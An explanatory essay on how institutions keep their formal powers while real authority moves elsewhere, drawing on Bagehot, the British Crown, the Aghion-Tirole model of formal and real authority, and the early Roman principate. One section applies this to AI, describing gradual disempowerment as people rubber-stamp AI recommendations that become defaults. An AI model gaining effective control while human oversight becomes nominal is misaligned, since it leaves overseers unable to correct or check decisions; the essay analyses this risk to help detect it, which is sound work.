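# Early warning signs that institutions keep their forms while losing their substance

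## What does it mean for an institution to keep its form and lose its substance?

An institution keeps its form and loses its substance when its members go on meeting, voting and signing as before while somebody else makes the decisions. This has happened to monarchs, parliaments and company boards, usually by small steps and often without any change in the law. Outsiders find it hard to see because the parts of the institution visible to them stay the same.

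The classic description comes from the English journalist Walter Bagehot. In *The English Constitution*, a set of essays published between 1865 and 1867, he divided old constitutions into "dignified" parts, which win people's loyalty, and "efficient" parts, which do the governing. He thought a state needed both, since a government has to gain authority before it can use it. In his day, the Queen headed the dignified part and the prime minister the efficient part. The cabinet, a committee of ministers whom Parliament in effect chose, really ruled. Constitutional theory, which described separate powers checking one another, had no good account of it.

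Bagehot saw the monarchy as a disguise that let the real rulers change without most people knowing, and he called the system a "disguised republic". He remarked that a London cabman told to drive to Downing Street, the seat of the government, had most likely never heard of it. He approved of the disguise because he thought most of his countrymen were unfit to choose a government, and he was glad to have them looking at the Queen. One can accept the observation without sharing that opinion. He thought people miss the change because each generation describes its government in inherited words and goes on repeating maxims that were true for its fathers.

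In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A law, contract, company charter or custom can confer the right, but none guarantees control. In their example, shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, which top executives may dominate, and those executives often rubber-stamp the projects that divisions propose. Rubber-stamping means approving a proposal without the knowledge or practical freedom to refuse it.

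An institution has substance if its members have the power to change outcomes, so that if they had wanted something else, something else would have happened. This is hard to measure mainly because it depends on events that did not occur. A parliament that passes every government bill may agree with every bill or may be unable to stop one, and the voting record looks the same either way. Bagehot compared the American Electoral College with the British House of Commons. The founders of the United States meant the members of the Electoral College, who formally choose the president, to use their own judgement, but by the 1860s, Bagehot wrote, each member just "takes a ticket, and drops that ticket in an urn". British voters in 1857 likewise sent many members to the House of Commons to support Lord Palmerston. Those members must have looked much like the American electors when they took their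 seats, but within two years the same House had forced Palmerston out of office.

### Three tests of substance

Nobody can rerun history with different members in the seats. Three questions get some of the way there.

*Who sets the options?* People who can only choose among proposals that others have drawn up have less power than the formal act of choosing suggests. Bagehot thought this was true of the voters enfranchised by the Reform Act of 1832. At an election they chose which of two rich men to send to Parliament, and party leaders had already settled each man's programme. The voters could no more have originated the policy, he wrote, "than they could have made the solar system". But he allowed that in excited times the public mood dictates the topics and leaders have hardly any discretion, so who sets the options can change from one year to the next.

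An approval is only a formality if the person giving it cannot refuse. Bagehot thought the Queen could not refuse a bill passed by both Houses, and wrote that she "must sign her own death-warrant" if they sent it to her. Thousands of officers' commissions also waited for her signature, and some men received theirs years after leaving the army. George III used to read one class of documents before signing them, until Lord Thurlow told him it was nonsense to look at them because he could not understand them. Refusing is also difficult for people who get involved too late. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors who take no interest until the annual report arrives usually have to approve it.

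In a memorandum that the prime minister read to the Commons in 1852, Queen Victoria required Palmerston, as foreign secretary, to state clearly what he proposed, to leave it unaltered once she had approved it, and to send her drafts early enough for her to study them. Her requirements are still a good short description of what an approval needs in order to be a decision.

*Who can take the power back?* The Commons did so in 1857. Cases are harder to judge when the right survives on paper but an attempt to use it would fail. William IV dismissed his prime minister, Lord Melbourne, in 1834 and replaced him with Sir Robert Peel. Melbourne was back in office the next year, and no monarch has dismissed a prime minister since. *If the Queen Has No Reserve Powers Left* (Hazell and Morris, 2017) quotes the Cabinet Manual, the British government's guide to its workings, which says the episode "was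 regarded as having undermined the Sovereign".

The three tests can give different results. Bagehot's voters set no options, yet their representatives could bring down a ministry. An office can also fail all three tests and keep some influence. Bagehot said the monarch had the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn, and he expected a shrewd king with decades of experience to unsettle his ministers even when he could not change their course. He thought no sovereign could do good or harm when one united party held a majority, but a split among the parties might leave the monarch a real choice of prime minister. Evidence from quiet years can therefore be a poor guide to what an office could do in a crisis.

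### Abolition, delegation and accountable transfer

Openly abolishing an institution or power removes its form and substance together. In 2011 Parliament passed the Fixed-term Parliaments Act, which took away the Crown's power to dissolve Parliament, and in 2022 it repealed that Act and revived the power. Parliament debated both changes and put them in dated, written laws, so nobody needed special measurements to notice them.

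Delegation is harder to tell apart from loss. A board that leaves pricing to a manager keeps its power over prices only if it could take the work back. That depends on whether the directors would notice bad pricing and whether anyone else still knows how to set prices. Delegation can therefore turn into loss without any further decision, because the people who used to do the job retire. Even the formal right can lapse through disuse. When Queen Victoria tried to create peers for life, the House of Lords rejected her claim. According to Bagehot, the Lords accepted that the Crown had once had this power but held that it had lapsed because no monarch had used it for so long.

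In other cases the power really has gone for good, and the public is better off. Here the British Crown is the obvious example.

### The British Crown

Every bill still needs the monarch's agreement, the royal assent, to become law. UK Parliament's glossary entry *Royal Assent* affirms the monarch's right to refuse and calls the assent a formality. Queen Anne was the last to refuse, over a bill to settle the militia in Scotland, and according to Craig (2019), in *Could the Government Advise the Queen to Refuse Royal Assent*, she acted on her ministers' advice. The House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders* (2007) dates the refusal to 1708. PSA Parliaments' *Braking the law* (2020) explains that other accounts give 1707 because the English year then began on 25 March. George V very nearly withheld assent from the Irish Home Rule Bill in 1914, but his ministers talked him out of it.

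The Crown kept the choice of ministers for longer. According to Bagehot, George III was the real head of the government during the American war, and his prime minister, Lord North, carried on a war he hated because the king wanted it. *The Institution of Prime Minister* (2012), a history on the British government's website, cites the historian Robert Blake's view that in 1782–84 the monarch went from running the executive to holding a veto over who ran it, and that by 1834–35 party government had replaced the king's government.

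Some of the monarch's discretion in choosing a prime minister survived into living memory. Hazell and Morris describe George V persuading Ramsay MacDonald in 1931 to stay on at the head of a coalition. Until the Conservatives began electing their leader in 1965, the monarch took advice from senior party figures on who should succeed a Conservative prime minister who left office between elections. The Cabinet Manual of 2011 removed the remaining discretion, under which politicians are to work out who can command the Commons if no party wins a majority, and then tell the monarch.

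The office that gained all this power had very little form of its own. Sir Robert Walpole, whom historians usually count as the first prime minister, denied in 1741 that he was one. William Gladstone, who held the post four times, said in 1878 that nowhere "does so great a substance cast so small a shadow". According to *The Institution of Prime Minister*, the first statute to mention the office was a 1917 Act about the prime minister's country house.

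So the Crown has kept its form and lost nearly all its political power, but few people in Britain count this as a misfortune, because the power passed to ministers whom the Commons can remove. Reforms from 1867 onwards also widened the electorate that chooses the Commons. Hazell and Morris call the result in effect a democratic republic with monarchical forms, and suggest that politicians may accept the monarchy because it is powerless. It helps to apply the three tests to the people who live under the decisions as well as to the office that no longer makes them. A subject of George III who disliked the American war had almost no way to refuse it or to remove the man behind it, whereas a voter today who dislikes a government's policy can at least vote against that government at an election.

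This outcome was only partly happy, because for much of the nineteenth century the cabinet answered to a small, propertied electorate, and Bagehot was content with that. The institution that gains the power can later lose its substance too. The Labour politician Richard Crossman argued in the 1960s that cabinet government had finally become prime ministerial government. Harold Wilson, looking back on his own time in office, replied in effect that few prime ministers could dictate to their cabinets. Historians have not settled the matter.

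A formal power that its holder cannot use may still be useful to whoever controls the holder. In 2019 members of Parliament set out to pass Brexit legislation against the government's wishes, and some people suggested that ministers could advise the Queen to refuse assent. A group of constitutional lawyers objected in a letter to *The Times*, which Public Law for Everyone's *Royal Assent* (2019) reproduces. They called the Queen's role at that stage "purely ceremonial" and such advice unconstitutional. The legislation became law, and PSA Parliaments took this as confirmation that the royal veto has no practical force. But if ministers had tried it, the executive would have been using the monarch's veto against an elected house. Hazell and Morris had already said this was the only circumstance in which they could conceive of a refusal.

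### What an indicator is

Observers cannot measure an institution's substance directly, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, so they rely on indicators, which are things they can count or observe instead. A leading indicator changes before authority is lost, a coincident indicator changes during the loss, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Only a leading indicator leaves time to act before the loss, but it is also the most likely to raise a false alarm, because the loss may not happen.

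If monarchs lost control of the government between 1782 and 1835, as Blake's dates suggest, then the statute of 1917 and the Cabinet Manual of 2011 lagged the change by eighty years or more, too late to serve as warnings. William IV's failed dismissal of Melbourne was a coincident indicator, since it happened during the change. With hindsight, the best candidate for a leading indicator is monarchs' greater dependence on Parliament for tax revenue after the revolution of 1688. *The Institution of Prime Minister* traces Walpole's rise to that dependence, since the king needed him to deliver Parliament's votes. This is only one case, so it is weak evidence about which measures would be leading indicators elsewhere.

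The end of refusals of royal assent was a poor early warning that the Crown was losing power. Refusals stopped in 1708, more than seventy years before George III lost his grip on the executive, but for much of that time the king hardly needed a veto. Bagehot notes that royal patronage used to buy majorities in Parliament, so a bill the king detested was presumably unlikely to reach him. The Crown's override rate, the share of proposals that the person with formal authority rejects or changes, was zero both in 1770, when the king ran the government, and in 1870, when the monarch would have had no hope of doing so. To tell the two situations apart, an observer would have had to know who chose the ministers and who paid for the votes.

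Data on an institution's substance can also be hard to get, because those who benefit from its appearance have a reason to discourage anyone from measuring what lies behind it. No parliamentary committee had ever inquired into what the Queen did, and Bagehot wanted none, since he thought reverence for the monarchy depended on mystery: "We must not let in daylight upon magic." He conceded that the secrecy was in theory a defect, because a people cannot act against what it does not know.

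### Why the question now arises about AI

Governments and companies are starting to hand advice, routine decisions and a good deal of work to AI systems, while people keep the legal right to decide. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe how this could go wrong without a sudden takeover, which other writers call gradual disempowerment. Each act of delegation might be reasonable because the systems seem more capable or reliable, but together they could weaken the institutions through which people challenge and revise decisions. People could then keep formal authority after losing effective influence. Their argument is conditional, and they do not count delegation as disempowerment while people can still replace the systems or change the arrangement. The Crown's powers passed to ministers whom voters could remove, but power that passes to AI systems, or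 to the firms that run them, may not end up with anyone as accountable.

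## How does real authority move while formal authority stays put?

Real authority can change hands without any change in the rules because it depends partly on who knows enough to choose. Aghion and Tirole built their 1997 model on this idea, which they took from the sociologist Max Weber. He observed that officials can control much of the machinery they run without owning any of it. A superior with the right to reverse any decision will usually let her subordinate's decisions stand if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

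### The model

The model has two people, a principal who holds formal authority and an agent who works for her, such as a board and its managers or a thesis supervisor and a student. They can carry out one project or none, and they have at least three to choose from, which all look alike at the start. If they do nothing, both get zero. The principal's favourite project would earn her a profit $B$. The agent's favourite would give him a private benefit $b$, such as perks, experience or better career prospects. For each of them, at least one project is so bad that choosing at random is worse than doing nothing.

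Two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, measure congruence, which is how far the principal and the agent want the same outcome. Both are above 0 and at most 1. The principal expects $\alpha B$ if the agent's preferred project goes ahead, and the agent expects $\beta b$ if the principal's does.

The principal and the agent then each try to find out what the projects are worth. The principal learns everything with probability $E$ and otherwise learns nothing, and the agent does the same with probability $e$. Each can raise this probability by working harder, but the effort required, $g_P(E)$ for the principal and $g_A(e)$ for the agent, rises so steeply that neither finds it worthwhile to become certain.

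If the principal knows the payoffs, she picks her favourite and the agent's advice makes no difference. If only the agent knows them, he proposes his favourite. She could then do nothing and get zero, pick something else blindly and expect a loss, or accept his proposal and expect $\alpha B$. Since $\alpha B$ is more than zero, she accepts. If neither of them knows anything, nothing happens. Weighting these cases by their probabilities gives the two payoffs:

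$$u_P = EB + (1-E)e\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

$$u_A = E\beta b + (1-E)eb - g_A(e)$$

The agent has real authority when he knows the payoffs and the principal does not. This happens with probability $(1-E)e$, where $E$ is the probability that the principal learns the payoffs and $e$ is the probability that the agent does. She rubber-stamps his proposal because, given what she knows, she has no better option.

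Suppose $e$ is 0.9 and the principal starts with $E$ at 0.6. She decides 60% of the time, the agent decides 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9), and in the other 4% neither has a project to suggest. If she then receives so many more files that $E$ drops to 0.02, his share rises to 88% and hers falls to 2%, though she has the same title and the same right to refuse. How much this hurts her depends on their congruence, $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, her expected profit before effort costs falls from $0.92B$ to $0.81B$, and she might hardly notice. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, it falls from $0.64B$ to $0.11B$.

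Holding $e$ at 0.9 is a simplification, because in the model each person's effort responds to the other's:

$$(1-\alpha e)B = g_P'(E) \qquad (1-E)b = g_A'(e)$$

The left side of each equation is what a little more knowledge is worth to that person, and the right side is how burdensome it is to acquire. The agent works harder on his proposals when his boss is less likely to overrule him, and she checks less when he is more likely to bring her something good. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, a rise in $e$ from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces what extra checking is worth to her from $0.55B$ to $0.19B$. So if overload starts to shift authority towards the agent, both respond in ways that shift it further, until their efforts settle at a new level.

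Aghion and Tirole argue that the principal also gains from this, because the agent takes more initiative. They show that a firm does best when its managers have somewhat more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise, because the overload makes a promise not to interfere believable. An overloaded superior is therefore not enough to show that an institution is in trouble.

An uninformed principal may also benefit from her formal authority. If one of the projects would lose her money, she can refuse to sign until the agent gives her evidence she can verify that he isn't proposing that one.

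The model also assumes that an attempt to overrule the agent always works. It therefore covers authority that people lose because they know too little, but explains little about authority they lose because nobody would obey them. William IV, for example, knew that he did not want Melbourne as prime minister, but his dismissal of Melbourne still failed.

### Why the override rate misleads

The obvious way to check whether a principal still decides anything is to count how often she overrides the agent. In the paper's simplest case, only two projects are worth considering, and both people prefer the same one with probability $\alpha$. The principal overrides the agent when she knows the payoffs, which happens with probability $E$, and prefers the other project. She therefore overrides a share $E(1-\alpha)$ of his proposals. Since he has a proposal to make only with probability $e$, she overrides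 him in a share $Ee(1-\alpha)$ of all decisions.

Here are two principals who would look the same in the records. Both have an agent with $e$ at 0.9.

| | Attentive principal, like-minded agent | Inattentive principal, hostile agent |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 0.6 | 0.067 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Share of all decisions in which she overrides him | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Share of his proposals that she overrides | 6% | 6% |
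| Share of his proposals that she approves but would have replaced had she known the payoffs | 4% | 84% |

The last row is the one that matters, and nobody can work it out from a list of approvals and refusals.

Tracking the rate of overruling over time does not solve the problem. Suppose the attentive principal's rate falls from 6% of proposals to 0.2%. Overload could have cut $E$ from 0.6 to 0.02, or she may be checking as carefully as ever but now disagree with the agent about only one project in 300.

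A low rate of overrules can even be a sign of strength. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone counting overrules has to correct for self-censorship, since an agent who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. Political scientists have argued over the same problem in the United States Congress. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, Weingast and Moran used the Federal Trade Commission to argue against the common view that regulatory agencies had escaped congressional control. People who held that view pointed out that Congress rarely held hearings, reviewed budgets and appointments casually, and had members who knew little about the agencies' work. Wikisum's *Bureaucratic discretion or Congressional control*, a set of graduate students' notes on Weingast and Moran's 1983 article, gives the reasoning, which is that an agency that anticipates what Congress would punish usually looks, from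 outside, just like one that Congress does not control.

To tell such cases apart, an observer needs separate information about $E$ or $\alpha$. A seeded-flaw test, which plants known errors among real proposals, estimates $E$ fairly directly. Aghion and Tirole suggest using questionnaires and looking at who benefits from the decisions and who gets courted. Clinton et al. (2014) used a questionnaire to compare the influence of Congress and the president, surveying nearly 2,000 federal executives in 128 American agencies and bureaus. Courting is perhaps the most underrated of these signs. Lobbyists can lose money if they misjudge who makes the decisions, so when they stop visiting a committee's members and start visiting its staff, that is evidence that the staff now decide.

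### What shifts real authority, and what traces it leaves

Aghion and Tirole list several things that give a subordinate more real authority while the superior keeps formal authority. They say much less about how an outsider would spot each one, so most of the signs below are inferences from their model.

Overload is the easiest to see. When the model has many subordinates, the burden of checking depends on the principal's total attention. If that total is fixed, $E$ falls from 0.6 to 0.02 when she has thirty times as many files. An institution can count files per reviewer and minutes per file, and both change before any bad decision comes to light.

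A principal investigates an agent's proposal until the chance of finding a better project no longer justifies the wait. She stops sooner if the decision is urgent, because it will soon be out of date, or if she trusts the agent. With enough trust, she signs without looking. The sign of urgency to check is the time between a proposal's arrival and its deadline. An agent may have a reason to submit a proposal late if the principal would dislike it, but not if she would like it, so late proposals on contested matters are more suspicious than late proposals in general. Queen Victoria was guarding against late submission when she told Palmerston to send her drafts early.

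The paper mentions lenient rules in its summary but has no section on them. In the closest arrangement it describes, the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop him afterwards, but only with some effort or expense. She therefore steps in only when enough is at stake to justify it. Presidential impeachments and company takeovers work this way. A shift to this arrangement leaves a written trace, because someone has to replace prior approval with later review or change who must give reasons.

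AI systems can gain influence by the same route. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) compares two arrangements for the same system. In one, staff can question its recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the recommendations are default assignments, and staff must justify any departure. The second arrangement gives the system more influence without changing what it can do. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' experience with AI in three fields, found that the AI's output was the default directive in all five of its management cases. One worker called the recommendation "the starting point".

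A superior may also let things pass on purpose, because subordinates keep bringing her ideas if she is known for intervening only in important matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because she knows what she is letting through. Her few overrides should then concern large matters, but a superior with little time will also spend it on the largest matters, so the pattern of overrides doesn't show whether she let the rest pass on purpose. Asking her about the small things she approved is a better test, since a superior who chose to let them pass can say what she disliked about them.

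Adding superiors can increase or reduce an agent's real authority. Partners who share the profits each have less reason to check the agent's proposals, so under ordinary assumptions about costs the agent gains authority. Superiors with different aims may each investigate and veto more, or the agent may play them off against one another. If the agent does this, we would expect proposals to go first to whichever superior is most likely to agree.

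Better measurement of results also gives the agent more real authority. If his pay depends on results, he works harder on proposals and his boss sees less need to check them. The visible sign of this shift is that targets replace inspection. At General Electric in the 1980s, head office ran its long-established businesses through budgets and bonuses and gave them little attention, but stayed closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure.

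Another sign that real authority has moved is a change in what subordinates pass upwards. In the model, an agent gets $b$ from his own favourite project and $\beta b$ from his boss's. He gets $\beta b$ for certain if she learns the payoffs, and otherwise has a chance $e$ of getting $b$. He therefore gains from a better-informed boss only if $\beta$ is greater than $e$. An agent with $e$ at 0.9 helps his boss check his work only if her favourite project would give him more than 90% of what his own would. A switch from full documents to short summaries may therefore be an early sign, though busy bosses also ask for summaries.

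The number of proposals is a worse guide. In the 1997 model, employees show more initiative when they are supervised less. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) shows that this effect can reverse when a manager's checking makes the employee's work more valuable. Its example is Apple under Steve Jobs, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box. His designers said his interventions motivated them. Where work is collaborative in this way, an absent boss may get fewer proposals.

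### Structures that never controlled the work

All of this assumes that the principal once made the decisions. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), a founding paper in the sociology of organisations, describes formal structures that may never have controlled the work. Organisations adopt departments, procedures and professional titles because courts, funders and the public expect them. A firm may commission econometric forecasts that none of its staff read or believe, because the forecasts reassure investors and make the firm's decisions look prudent if they later fail.

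Structures adopted for this reason often fit the work badly, and a close inspection would put the mismatch on record. So organisations separate their formal structure from the work itself, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Staff sort out the real work informally, and managers assume that everyone is acting in good faith. Inspections still take place, but as ceremonies. Outsiders such as boards of trustees and accrediting agencies go along with this because they also prefer to take credentials at face value.

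The typical signs are vague goals, missing data on results and elaborate displays of confidence. Hospitals count patients treated and avoid information on cure rates. Organisations in the same field have nearly identical organisation charts but very different practices. The choice of what to evaluate can also be a sign. Meyer and Rowan thought the American federal government usually evaluated programmes it only partly controlled rather than its own.

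These examples illustrate a theory, and the paper does not test them. It also does not claim that decoupled organisations perform worse. When official rules make no sense, good faith may get the best work out of the people under them.

### Rules that stay while their effects change

Political scientists have also studied institutions that change slowly, over decades, and this is closer to what happened to the Crown. Mahoney and Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), start from the fact that somebody has to interpret and enforce every rule, which leaves room to change what the rule does. Besides outright replacement, they describe three kinds of gradual change.

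Drift happens when circumstances change and nobody updates a rule to match. As Japan's population moved to the cities, the governing Liberal Democratic Party held on to power partly by neglecting to move parliamentary seats there too. In layering, people add new rules beside the old ones. European conservatives who could not abolish public pensions added voluntary private ones, hoping these would gradually matter more. Conversion means using an existing rule for a new purpose. The US Congress deliberately made the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission weak in 1964, but officials and civil rights groups took cases to court until the country had one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. This case shows that an institution can also gain substance without a change in its founding law.

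Mahoney and Thelen expect the type of change to depend on whether defenders of the old rules can block new ones and how much discretion the rules leave to those who apply them. Strong defenders tend to produce drift if the rules are loose and layering if they are tight. Weak defenders and loose rules tend to produce conversion. Mahoney and Thelen count the decline of monarchies as drift, because kings could veto a new constitution but could not stop parliaments from developing around them.

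The legal text doesn't show drift, so an observer has to compare the rule with whatever it governs, for instance by counting voters per seat. To detect layering, an observer can track how much business still goes through the old part, and to detect conversion, they can follow court rulings and enforcement. In practice the types are hard to tell apart. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, complained that research on them had produced no clear indicators for doing so, and proposed some.

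### Where the three accounts expect different signs

All three accounts can explain why an institution checks very little, but they differ on what would happen if checking became easier. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal would check more and recover some of her authority. Meyer and Rowan would expect an organisation with something to hide to keep avoiding inspection, or to hold more inspections that find nothing. Mahoney and Thelen would ask who gains from leaving the rule alone, since easier checking would not weaken that group. Giving an institution better oversight tools and watching whether it uses them is therefore a useful and fairly inexpensive experiment.

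A new oversight committee could be decoration, in Meyer and Rowan's view, or a layer that will eventually take over the old body's job, in Mahoney and Thelen's. On Meyer and Rowan's view, a burst of new committees and policies might mean that the substance is thin. The test is whether the committee later changed any decision.

Decisions that increasingly suit the people who prepare them are a sign of the 1997 mechanism. Drift ought to favour whoever is blocking an update of the rules, who may have no part in daily decisions. In a decoupled organisation, practices vary from office to office, and there may be no consistent winner. The timescales also differ. A reviewer's workload can triple within a year, but drift may take decades to become visible, and by then few people remember what the rule used to do.

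### An AI system in the agent's place

In the 1997 model, a person who cannot judge a proposal will approve it if they expect it to be better than nothing. This important part of the model also applies when the proposal comes from an AI adviser, but other parts fit AI advisers badly.

In the principal-agent model, the agent's proposals differ from what the principal would choose because the agent wants private benefits, such as perks and a career. A commercial AI system has no career, but its recommendations can still lean in a particular direction. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, attributes this to alignment training, in which the vendor adjusts a model towards chosen values before selling access to it. Park tested four models on 20 two-option business decisions and on tasks that required them to rank stakeholders. In one comparison of an open model before and after alignment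 training, the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to, and it ranked the stakeholders differently.

Park also derives how much freedom a model needs to reverse a recommendation, measured as a distance between probability distributions in nats. A model that favours one option 90% of the time under neutral wording needs about 0.5 nats, and one that favours it 99% of the time needs about 1.6. The vendor sets the limit on this freedom, and customers cannot raise it by rewriting their instructions.

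Aghion and Tirole suggest that a principal can raise congruence, $\alpha$, by choosing and training her staff and planning their careers. With a bought-in model, the vendor controls much of this but takes no part in the decision. Park calls this arrangement "stacked delegation". It also means that many customers may get the same bias at once, which would be unusual among human subordinates. Anyone asking whom the decisions benefit should therefore include the vendor.

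The agent's effort cost also fits AI poorly. In the original model, leaving the agent alone helps because he works harder. Athey, Bryan and Gans point out in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that an AI system has no significant effort costs once built. Its proposals will not improve when its supervisor stops reading them, so the main argument for tolerating overload disappears.

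Athey and colleagues rebuilt the model with an AI system and a human worker both advising an organisation. They found that the human tries less hard as the AI gets better, whether or not the human has the final say. In their worked example, when the AI has the final say, the human's chance of finding a good project is one minus the AI's. If the human shares all the organisation's aims, the organisation gets the full value of its best project with no AI, three quarters of it with an AI that succeeds half the time, and the full value again only when the AI is perfect. They conclude that an organisation may sometimes do better with a less reliable system, because people then try harder. The exact figures depend on a cost function chosen for convenience, but the direction of the effect does not.

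The principal's real authority also depends on where her knowledge comes from. In the 1997 model, she investigates all the projects herself. If an AI system draws up the list of projects, she may learn a lot about the options on it but nothing about the ones it left out. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes the general point that whoever controls which alternatives people see can shape a decision without any right to approve it.

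Finally, the agent in the model admits when he has learned nothing, but a language model can produce a fluent recommendation whether or not it has good grounds for one. That weakens the case for approving recommendations without checking them. Suppose an adviser always proposes something, and an ungrounded proposal leaves the principal worse off by $L$ on average. Approving without checking then benefits her only if $e\alpha B$ is greater than $(1-e)L$. With $e$ and $\alpha$ both at 0.9, she should start checking once $L$ exceeds about eight times $B$. A principal may be well within that limit when she approves routine purchases, but probably not when she approves military strikes.

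## What changed first when old offices outlived their power?

New rulers have often kept an old office in place while holding its power themselves. Augustus, the first Roman emperor, kept the Republic's consuls and elections. Under the last Merovingian kings of the Franks, the head of the royal household governed. The Abbasid caliphs of Baghdad lived on an allowance from their generals, and in medieval Japan a family of regents ruled through child shoguns, who held their title from an emperor. In all these cases, somebody gained control of soldiers, revenue, appointments or information well before anyone changed the titles, though the order in which they gained them varied.

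Comparing the cases requires two dates for each. The first is the date of the earliest trace that a well-placed person could have counted at the time. The second is the date of open recognition, when an official act or document first stated plainly who held the power. Both dates depend on judgement, and some reasonable alternatives would change the answer substantially.

### Rome

The citizens of the Roman Republic met in assemblies to pass laws and to elect each year's magistrates, who were headed by two consuls. The senate, a council of mostly former magistrates, steered policy. By 30 BC civil war had left a single commander, Octavian, in control of all the armies. In *The Deeds of the Divine Augustus*, his account of his career, he states that in 28 and 27 BC he handed the state back to the senate and people, and that the senate then named him Augustus. He claims that he ranked above everyone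 afterwards, but that "of power I possessed no more than those who were my colleagues".

Scholars usually read this sentence as Augustus's theory of his own position, that he led by influence and had no extra legal power. Rowe (2013), in *Reconsidering the Auctoritas of Augustus*, disagrees. No other ancient source gives the idea any weight, and he thinks Augustus was probably alluding to being placed at the head of the senate's roll in 28 BC. On either reading, the claim to have no extra legal power could be true of each office separately and still mislead, because nobody else held so many powers at once.

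In Rome, the soldiers' loyalty changed first. *The Annals*, which Tacitus wrote about a century after Augustus died, describes Augustus winning over the troops with gifts and the people with cheap grain, then gradually taking on the work of the senate, the magistrates and the laws. In the translation that MIT hosts, the process begins when there is no longer "any army of the Commonwealth".

In 27 BC Augustus and the senate divided the provinces between them. Cassius Dio, in his *Roman History*, written two centuries later, gives the official reason in a funeral speech for Augustus, which says that he took on the troublesome provinces and gave back the peaceful ones. Elsewhere Dio says more bluntly that the division left the senators unarmed. Most of the legions were in the troublesome provinces. Perhaps five or six legions still served under governors Augustus had not chosen. When he died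 in AD 14, only one of the 25 legions did, in Africa.

The state's finances changed next. Augustus records that he rescued the public treasury four times with a total of 150 million sesterces of his own money, and that in AD 6 he put another 170 million into a new fund for soldiers' retirement bonuses.

Control of information also moved from the senate to the emperor. Augustus stopped the publication of the senate's proceedings. After he died, his successor, Tiberius, had a document read to the senators that listed the empire's troops, fleets, taxes and payments, which Augustus had written in his own hand. Tacitus also reports that a palace adviser warned Tiberius's mother, Livia, not to let him refer everything to the senate.

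By AD 14, Roman soldiers knew that power no longer lay with the senate. When the legions in Pannonia, on the Danube, mutinied that year, Tiberius's son told them that their demands were a matter for the senate. They shouted back that nobody consulted the senate about battles and executions, and asked why pay should be different.

Some ceremonies changed almost at once. When Octavian returned to Rome in 29 BC, a consul offered public sacrifices for his arrival, which had never happened before, according to a passage of Dio in the Classical Association's *Ancient History A Level Roman Period Study Timespan 1* (2026). He held a triumph that August. This was the victory parade of a general who had fought under his own command, and the highest honour a Roman politician could win. The magistrates walked behind his chariot, although custom put them in front. *Die performative Inszenierung der familialen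 Sieghaftigkeit*, a German study of how Augustus's family celebrated its victories, describes this change and what followed. Lucius Cornelius Balbus, in 19 BC, was the last general from outside the ruler's family to hold a triumph. Only the governorship of Africa still gave senators a real chance to qualify for one. Victorious governors received triumphal insignia instead.

Most historians think Augustus was reserving the triumph for his possible heirs. Flower (2020), in *Augustus, Tiberius, and the End of the Roman Triumph*, argues that he was trying to end it for everyone, including his relatives, and that Tiberius resisted. A Roman could have noticed the decline by counting triumphs, without knowing the motive, but he would have had to count for more than a few years because a short gap could have been chance.

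Elections changed more slowly. In 19 BC, after riots and murders during a contest for the consulship, the senators sent envoys to Augustus, and Cassius Dio reports that he appointed one of them consul. A law of AD 5 let ten voting groups of senators and knights (the wealthy class below the senators) make a preliminary choice among candidates for the higher offices. Tacitus dates the decisive step to AD 14, when the election of praetors (the magistrates just below the consuls) moved from the citizens' voting ground to the senate. The people only grumbled, and the senators were glad to stop paying for votes.

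Inscriptions complicate that date. The University of Macerata's *Lex tabulae Hebanae = lex Valeria Aurelia*, a teaching summary, lists laws of AD 20 and 23 that each added five more voting groups, so the voting procedure was still considered worth changing nine years after it had supposedly lost its purpose. Most likely, the senate now settled the result and the assembly confirmed it. By AD 37 an inscription could describe a man as designated consul by the senate on Tiberius's recommendation, without mentioning voters. Historians dispute how free elections had been under Augustus, and some think that even the consulship was still genuinely contested then.

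The number of candidates per post may be the better measure. Tiberius named twelve candidates for the praetorship, and the senate had no power to reject four of them. His successor, Caligula, formally returned the elections to the people in AD 38, but by then candidates had lost the habit of competing for votes. According to Dio, there were usually no more candidates than posts, or the candidates settled the result among themselves, and Caligula soon abolished the elections again.

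A count of laws would have shown very little change. *Some Augustan Legislation*, a list from California State University, Northridge, includes a law of 12 BC making Augustus chief priest, another of 8 BC renaming a month after him, and further laws up to AD 13. The last law an assembly is known to have passed dates from Nerva's reign (AD 96–98).

Augustus's manners would also have reassured an observer. Cassius Dio writes that he gave his opinion among the last in the senate, so that others could form their own, and that when he sat as a judge his vote counted the same as anyone else's. Dio's account of the trial of Marcus Primus, which he places in 22 BC, is more revealing. Primus, a governor of Macedonia, was charged with starting a war and claimed in his defence that Augustus had approved it, even though Macedonia was one of the provinces that Augustus had given back. Augustus came to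 court and denied approving it. Even if Primus was lying, he evidently thought that claiming Augustus's approval might save him.

The earliest surviving document that plainly sets out the emperor's power is a law of AD 69–70 that allows Vespasian to do whatever he judges to be in the public interest. Dio, who wrote in the third century and had no need to be tactful, states that Rome had become a monarchy again.

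### The Merovingian kings

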